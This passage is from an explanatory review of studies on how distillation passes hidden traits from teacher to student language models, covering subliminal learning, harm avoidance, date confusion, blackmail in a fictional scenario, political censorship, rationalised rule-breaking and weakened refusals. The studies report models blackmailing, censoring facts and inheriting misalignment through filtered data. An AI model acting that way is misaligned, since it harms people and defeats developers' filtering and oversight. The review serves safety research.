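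The teachers answered 16,364 science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only the questions that every version had answered correctly at least once. None of the training data contained a harmful request or a refusal. Three students, each with a different base model, trained on one teacher's answers at a time. The researchers repeated the experiment with teachers made from Mistral Small 3.2, whose rates were 48.0% and 21.2%. The table shows the students' harm avoidance.

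| Teacher family and student | Before distillation | Harm-accepting teacher | Unaltered teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Share of the teachers' gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% | 0.88 |
| Qwen3, Granite 4.1 8B | 24.1% | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% | 0.75 |
| Qwen3, Ministral 8B | 14.0% | 18.9% | 25.1% | 34.2% | 0.48 |
| Mistral, Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 30.8% | 26.6% | 44.3% | 0.51 |
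| Mistral, Granite 4.1 8B | 24.1% | 30.3% | 31.0% | 30.7% | 0.01 |
| Mistral, Ministral 8B | 14.0% | 10.4% | 11.3% | 16.4% | 0.22 |

The last column is the transfer ratio, measured between the two opposite teachers. With the Qwen3 teachers, every student followed the expected order. With the Mistral teachers, Granite's students barely differed, and the study does not establish why.

Granite's results also show why the unaltered teacher was needed as a control. Training on the harm-accepting Qwen3 teacher's answers raised Granite's rate of avoiding harm from 24.1% to 28.1%. Training on the unaltered teacher's answers to the same questions raised it to 44.7%, almost 17 points higher than with the harm-accepting teacher. Without that comparison, the harm-accepting teacher would have seemed to make Granite more careful.

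The largest gap, 27.7 points, came from one of three training runs with Qwen2.5-7B. The other two gave 18.7 and 23.2. Granite's gaps with the Qwen3 teachers were 23.5, 18.6 and 16.7. On average across the runs, Qwen2.5-7B inherited about 74% of the teachers' difference and Granite about 62%, which is still a lot for training data about science.

The scoring could distort these figures because it counted replies that named both options or neither as failing to avoid harm. A student that had only become more hesitant would therefore look more willing to accept harm. The students showed no consistent differences in how often they complied with harmful requests, but their teachers had not differed significantly either, so this isn't evidence that such habits resist transfer.

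### The tokens that carried the disposition

Tang and Yen looked for divergence tokens to find out how science answers could carry an attitude to harm. They gave both teachers the same partial answer and compared their predictions for the next token. A token counted as a divergence token if the teacher that wrote the answer predicted it and the other teacher predicted a different one. Only about 2% of tokens qualified, and most were ordinary words or punctuation. The word "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers, but never in the other teacher's.

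The researchers then trained new students with the divergence tokens left out, and control students with an equal number of randomly chosen tokens left out. For Granite, the gap between students of opposite teachers was 26.1 points in the control students and 9.5 points in those trained without divergence tokens, a 64% reduction. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gaps were 27.1 and 19.6 points, a 28% reduction.

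The Granite result is the more convincing of the two, because 9.5 is well below the smallest gap in its three ordinary runs. Qwen's 19.6 falls within the range of its ordinary runs, so chance in training might account for some of the reduction. (Leaving out random positions barely changed Qwen's gap, which suggests that runs with the same random seed are more comparable than that range implies.)

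Paraphrasing the answers did not remove the disposition. Each of the three untrained students paraphrased the Qwen3 teachers' answers, and all three students then trained on each set of paraphrases. In all nine combinations, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often than the student of the harm-accepting teacher.

The rewriter also affected the student. Training on the unaltered teacher's answers lowered Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance by 14.5 points when Ministral had rewritten them and raised it by 18.6 points when Granite had. The rewriters' own rates don't explain this, since both avoided harm less often than Qwen did before training. A developer who paraphrases training data to remove a teacher's influence should therefore treat the rewriter as another source of influence on the student.

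On-policy distillation transferred the disposition without any text from the teacher. With the Qwen3 teachers and 6,943 questions, the gap averaged 7.4 points over three runs for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.1 for Granite. These gaps are smaller than those from training on text, but the questions and training settings also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that on-policy distillation is safer.

Later safety training with DPO made all the tested students more harm-avoidant. It reduced the difference between students of harm-accepting and unaltered teachers but did not remove it. For Granite, the student of the harm-accepting teacher was 16.6 points below the student of the unaltered teacher before DPO and 7.0 points below afterwards. For Qwen2.5-7B, the difference fell only from 14.6 to 12.8 points.

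### Subliminal learning and the shared base model

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait through data unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues introduced the term with their owl experiment, in which the control student trained on numbers that the same model generated without the instruction to love owls. They also tested whether misalignment transfers this way. A misaligned teacher wrote reasoning for mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless. The student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

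In the original experiments, numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano influenced a student based on the same model but not one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because they started from the same checkpoint.

Cloud and colleagues also proved that, if teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. A simplified version for a squared-error loss shows why. Suppose the teacher acquired its trait through a small change δ in its weights. On any prompt, its output then differs from the student's by about *J*δ, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. A training step of size η moves the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*δ. The overlap between that movement and the teacher's change is

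$$\delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\delta\right)=\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2$$

This can't be negative, whatever the prompt is about. If the student has different starting weights, it has a different *J*, and the guarantee no longer holds.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism for how a student picks up a trait from its teacher's outputs. A steering vector is a direction that pushes a model's behavior towards a trait when added to the model's internal activations. Telling a teacher to love cats shifted its activations in one main direction, and training a student on numbers the teacher generated shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Undoing that shift in the student removed more than half of the trait.

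The mechanism also predicted which traits would transfer. The researchers added a vector for each of 16 animals directly to an untrained Qwen model. Four had no effect, and the student did not pick up a preference for any of those animals. Steering vectors from one model were much less useful for predicting another model's text, which would explain why transfer between models is weak.

Weak transfer does occur, however. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what the teacher and student had in common, using small Pythia and OLMo models. They counted the runs in which the student was more likely than every control student to name the teacher's favourite animal, and measured the rise in probability in those runs.

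| What teacher and student shared | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the lower counts are far above chance. For Pythia models with different starting weights and data order, 5,010 runs exceeded every control, while chance would produce more than 586 such runs only 5% of the time. The effect therefore doesn't require a shared starting point, but without one it is usually too small for an ordinary test to detect.

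Part of the signal came from how often each number appeared. The researchers replaced the teacher's number sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. In Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained, but only 5% to 36% remained in OLMo models.

They also found that a teacher's measured preference doesn't fully determine what its student inherits. Some teachers had learned to love bears from synthetic documents. When the statements about bears were moved from the end of each document to the beginning, the teacher was about as fond of bears, but its student inherited substantially less of that fondness. Two teachers with the same value profile could also produce students with different profiles, so testing the teacher can't replace testing the student.

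The two papers disagree on some details. Blank and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning needs an adaptive optimiser, a training method that scales the step for each weight separately. But Tang and colleagues obtained it with plain gradient descent at a higher learning rate. They also found that a steering vector's effectiveness in their Pythia models no longer predicted transfer once they accounted for the strength of the teacher's preference.

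### Traits that remained after deletion

Experiments that implant a preference for an animal in the teacher leave open whether ordinary teachers pass on habits nobody intended. In 2026, Google DeepMind studied three such habits in its Gemini models: doubting that the year was really 2026 when summarising documents dated that year (date confusion), expressing distress after being told repeatedly that an answer was wrong (negative emotion), and blackmailing someone in a contrived fictional scenario.

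The student was Gemini 3 Flash before any fine-tuning. The researchers took 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model that did not show date confusion or blackmail, and trained the student on different sets of answers to them. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the student showed both habits. When the answers were those originally used to train Olmo, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, the habits largely disappeared. Students of two other teachers, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, also tended to follow their teachers' rates of these habits.

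Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers switched to the Olmo prompts, and then hardly depended on which model had answered them. The original Gemini prompts may include frustrating situations that the Olmo prompts lack.

The researchers then looked for the answers responsible. On 734 prompts, one of the two sets of answers mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for those prompts and Olmo's for the rest was enough to cause date confusion, and doing the reverse prevented it. Yet deleting the 734 prompts and keeping Gemini's answers for the rest had almost no effect on date confusion. Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 prompts that involved roleplay.

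Deletion probably fails because the remaining answers contain milder traces of the habit, or imply the kind of assistant that would have it. A replacement answer shows the student different behavior in the relevant situation. The link to particular prompts is stronger for date confusion, which none of the other tested subsets affected more than expected. Almost every subset affected blackmail, including one of 89 refusals that made up less than 1% of the data.

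Google DeepMind took these results as evidence against subliminal learning, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different starting weights. That argument is less decisive now that weak transfer has appeared between models with different starting weights. Still, the effect depends so heavily on the content of the prompts that it looks more like ordinary generalisation from the teacher's answers.

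The finding also holds for open models. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda) describes a replication in which negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship passed between models, even when the training data excluded examples that obviously showed the trait. Each teacher answered 20,000 prompts drawn from the same Olmo training data.

| Trait | Teacher and its rate | Student | Before | After |
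|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Gemma 4 31B, about 100% | Qwen3.5-9B base model | – | 0–1% |
| Blackmail | Gemma 4 31B, about 100% | Nemotron 3 Super | 5% | 26% |
| Denying documented facts about China | Qwen3.5-9B, 44% | Llama 3.2 3B base model | 1% | 35% |

The 26% for Nemotron combines three training runs that ranged from 21% to 31%. Deleting the 844 roleplay prompts left the rate at 26%, but replacing their answers with those of a model that rarely blackmails cut it to 9%. This closely matches the Gemini result. The failed transfer to Qwen shows that a teacher that blackmails nearly every time may still have no measurable effect on its student.

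Negative emotion transferred from the teacher, Gemma 3 27B, to its student, Qwen3.5-9B, in a milder form. After filtering removed every answer with detectable negative emotion, the student averaged 0.68 on a 0-to-10 scale. Stricter filtering, which removed about twice as many answers, lowered this only to 0.63. A student of Llama 3.1 70B scored lower than either, so the training procedure alone doesn't explain the distress.

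A filter flagged only 4 of the 20,000 answers as sensitive to China, and the 35% censorship rate in the table is for the student trained without them. Adding 660 questions about China with Qwen's own answers raised the student's rate to 48%. Adding the same questions with answers from a more honest model lowered it to about 5%.

### A censoring teacher that passed on nothing

Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) tested the same kind of trait in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* and found no transfer. They work at CTGT, a company that trains models for finance and has a commercial interest in showing that Chinese teachers are safe to use. But CTGT has published its prompts, scoring instructions and models, so others can check the result.

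The teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash and the student was OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, which learned from the teacher's financial reasoning. To measure censorship, the researchers wrote 152 pairs of questions, each matching a question about China with a similar one about another country. One pair matched the famine of the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Another matched a freeze on bank deposits in Henan with one in Cyprus. Four judge models from different developers scored every answer from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more censorship. The difference between the two scores in a pair separates avoidance of Chinese topics from a general reluctance to discuss difficult events.

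| Model, on the 76 political pairs | Questions about China | Matched questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher | 71.2 | 25.8 | +45.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before distillation | 15.8 | 15.3 | +0.4 |
| Student trained on the teacher's answers | 14.1 | 15.5 | −1.4 |
| Student trained on its own corrected answers | 15.5 | 15.2 | +0.3 |

Each gap uses only pairs with two valid scores, so it can differ slightly from the difference between the averages. The other 76 pairs concerned economic events. Across all 152 pairs, the teacher's gap was 32.0, which implies a gap of about 19 on the economic pairs. The three versions of GPT-OSS-120B had overall gaps between 2.6 and 3.9.

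The measurement was sensitive enough to detect a transfer like Llama's. Llama closed nearly 80% of the gap to its teacher, and the same share of a 45-point gap would be about 36 points. The student's score on the questions about China fell slightly, so the comparison with matched questions wasn't masking a general increase in censorship.

The training data is probably the most important difference between the two studies. Llama was trained on general prompts, some of which may have touched on politics without mentioning China. GPT-OSS was trained on financial reasoning, which rarely reveals how a teacher treats governments or disputed events. But Tang and Yen found that a teacher's answers about science could pass on its attitude to harm, so a narrow subject doesn't guarantee that a student won't inherit such attitudes.

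The students also differed in how far earlier training had settled their answers. Llama 3.2 3B was a small base model with no training as an assistant, so it had to learn from Qwen how an assistant answers political questions. GPT-OSS-120B had already learned to answer such questions openly, and the financial data contained nothing that would change this. But Nemotron had been through similar training and still learned to blackmail, so existing training doesn't always stop a student from picking up new behavior.

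The replication's high learning rate could also have contributed, since a higher rate tends to change a student more. To find out which of these explanations matters most, a developer could cross the two designs by training Llama on the financial answers and GPT-OSS on the general ones, with the same censoring teacher and the same settings. If only the students given general answers became censored, the data would be the cause.

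### Permitted choices and borderline refusals

Most of the training sets so far contained few value judgments. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, Koghuashvili (2026) trained students directly on a teacher's answers to dilemmas. Motivated reasoning means finding justifications for a choice one already favours. The teacher was a version of Qwen3.5-9B that had learned to favour gambles over guaranteed outcomes and sometimes rationalised its choices. The original Qwen3.5-9B served as a control teacher.

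Each teacher produced three datasets. One contained dilemmas where either option was allowed, another had dilemmas where a rule required the guaranteed option, and the third was 10% rule-bound dilemmas and 90% everyday tasks. Six Qwen students each trained on one dataset, including the teacher's reasoning. Students of the altered teacher learned to rationalise breaking the rule. Koghuashvili confirmed the transfer in Gemma 4 12B and in DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Llama student.

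The transfer could happen even when the student had trained only on dilemmas where either option was allowed, which are close to edge cases. A student that picks up its teacher's leaning on these dilemmas may carry it into cases where a rule does settle the answer. A drift test that scored only edge cases could miss this, so the test also needs to measure changes on the anchors.

Training a student on its teacher's careful answers to difficult requests can also move it away from the teacher. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three smaller models on OpenAI's o1-mini's refusals of harmful requests in several languages. The teacher was safer than any of the students, but the students generally became less safe after training. Removing borderline refusals, in which the teacher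 engaged with a sensitive subject while staying within its limits, reduced or reversed the loss of safety.

The students may have learned to engage with such requests without learning where the teacher stopped. But the comparison was with the same students before distillation, so the design can't show that o1-mini's particular judgments caused the change. Fine-tuning alone can weaken safety training, even when the material is harmless. Tang and Yen saw a similar effect when they tried to repair their students by fine-tuning them on a public safety dataset, which lowered harm avoidance to below 8% in all four.

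### Which outcomes the designs could detect

These studies differ in the comparisons they make, but nearly all of them report an average rate of some trait.

| Study | Main comparison | Measure | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and Yen | Students of opposite teachers | Average harm avoidance | Directional shift due to the teacher |
| Google DeepMind | The same prompts with different answers | Average rates of three habits | Directional shift due to the answers |
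| Cloud and colleagues | Teachers with and without the trait | How often students show it | Directional shift due to the teacher |
| Yu and colleagues | Teacher's answers or the student's own | Average gap on matched questions | Directional shift on one subject |
| Koghuashvili | Altered and original teacher | Rationalised rule-breaking | Directional shift due to the teacher |
| Zhang and colleagues | Student before and after | Average rate of unsafe replies | Directional shift, but not its source |

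An average can show that students moved towards a trait but not whether they sharpened their teacher's judgments. In the Gemini experiments, students blackmailed more often than their teachers and showed less date confusion. The higher blackmail rate is consistent with sharpening, but the test repeats essentially one scenario, so it can't distinguish sharpening from a uniform shift towards blackmail. For example, if the teacher blackmails 60% of the time and the student 80%, multiplying the teacher's log-odds by about 3.4 would produce that change, and so would adding about 1 to them.

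Tang and Yen had enough cases, with 1,048 scenarios in two versions each, but their models always chose the most probable next token. In answers without reasoning, a student that became more certain of every choice would have scored exactly the same as one whose certainty had not changed. This method can also exaggerate a shift if many scenarios are close to evenly split.

Scatter could go unnoticed in any of these averages, because opposite changes cancel out. Yu and colleagues' matched pairs are better at finding a change confined to one subject, but only if the researchers anticipated it. Liu and colleagues' opinion-mixture experiment is the main exception to the focus on averages. They compared the strength of models' preferences with the mixture of opinions in the models' training data.

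Implanted traits may also be easier to inherit than ordinary value judgments. An instruction to love owls pushes every relevant answer in the same direction, and Blank and colleagues' results suggest that students inherit such a push well because one steering vector captures most of it. A teacher's judgments on edge cases include exceptions, such as allowing a kind lie to a friend but not to a patient. One vector is unlikely to capture all of these exceptions, so a student might inherit the general leaning and lose them. The student's average judgment would then match the teacher's, but its judgments on individual cases would vary considerably around the teacher's.

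Tang and Yen's experiment could test this with modest changes. The teachers and students would answer a few hundred of the same scenarios about 20 times each, with random sampling switched on. Fitting a line to each student's log-odds against its teacher's would separate sharpening, directional shift and scatter. The students of the unaltered teacher would show how much of each to expect without the implanted disposition.
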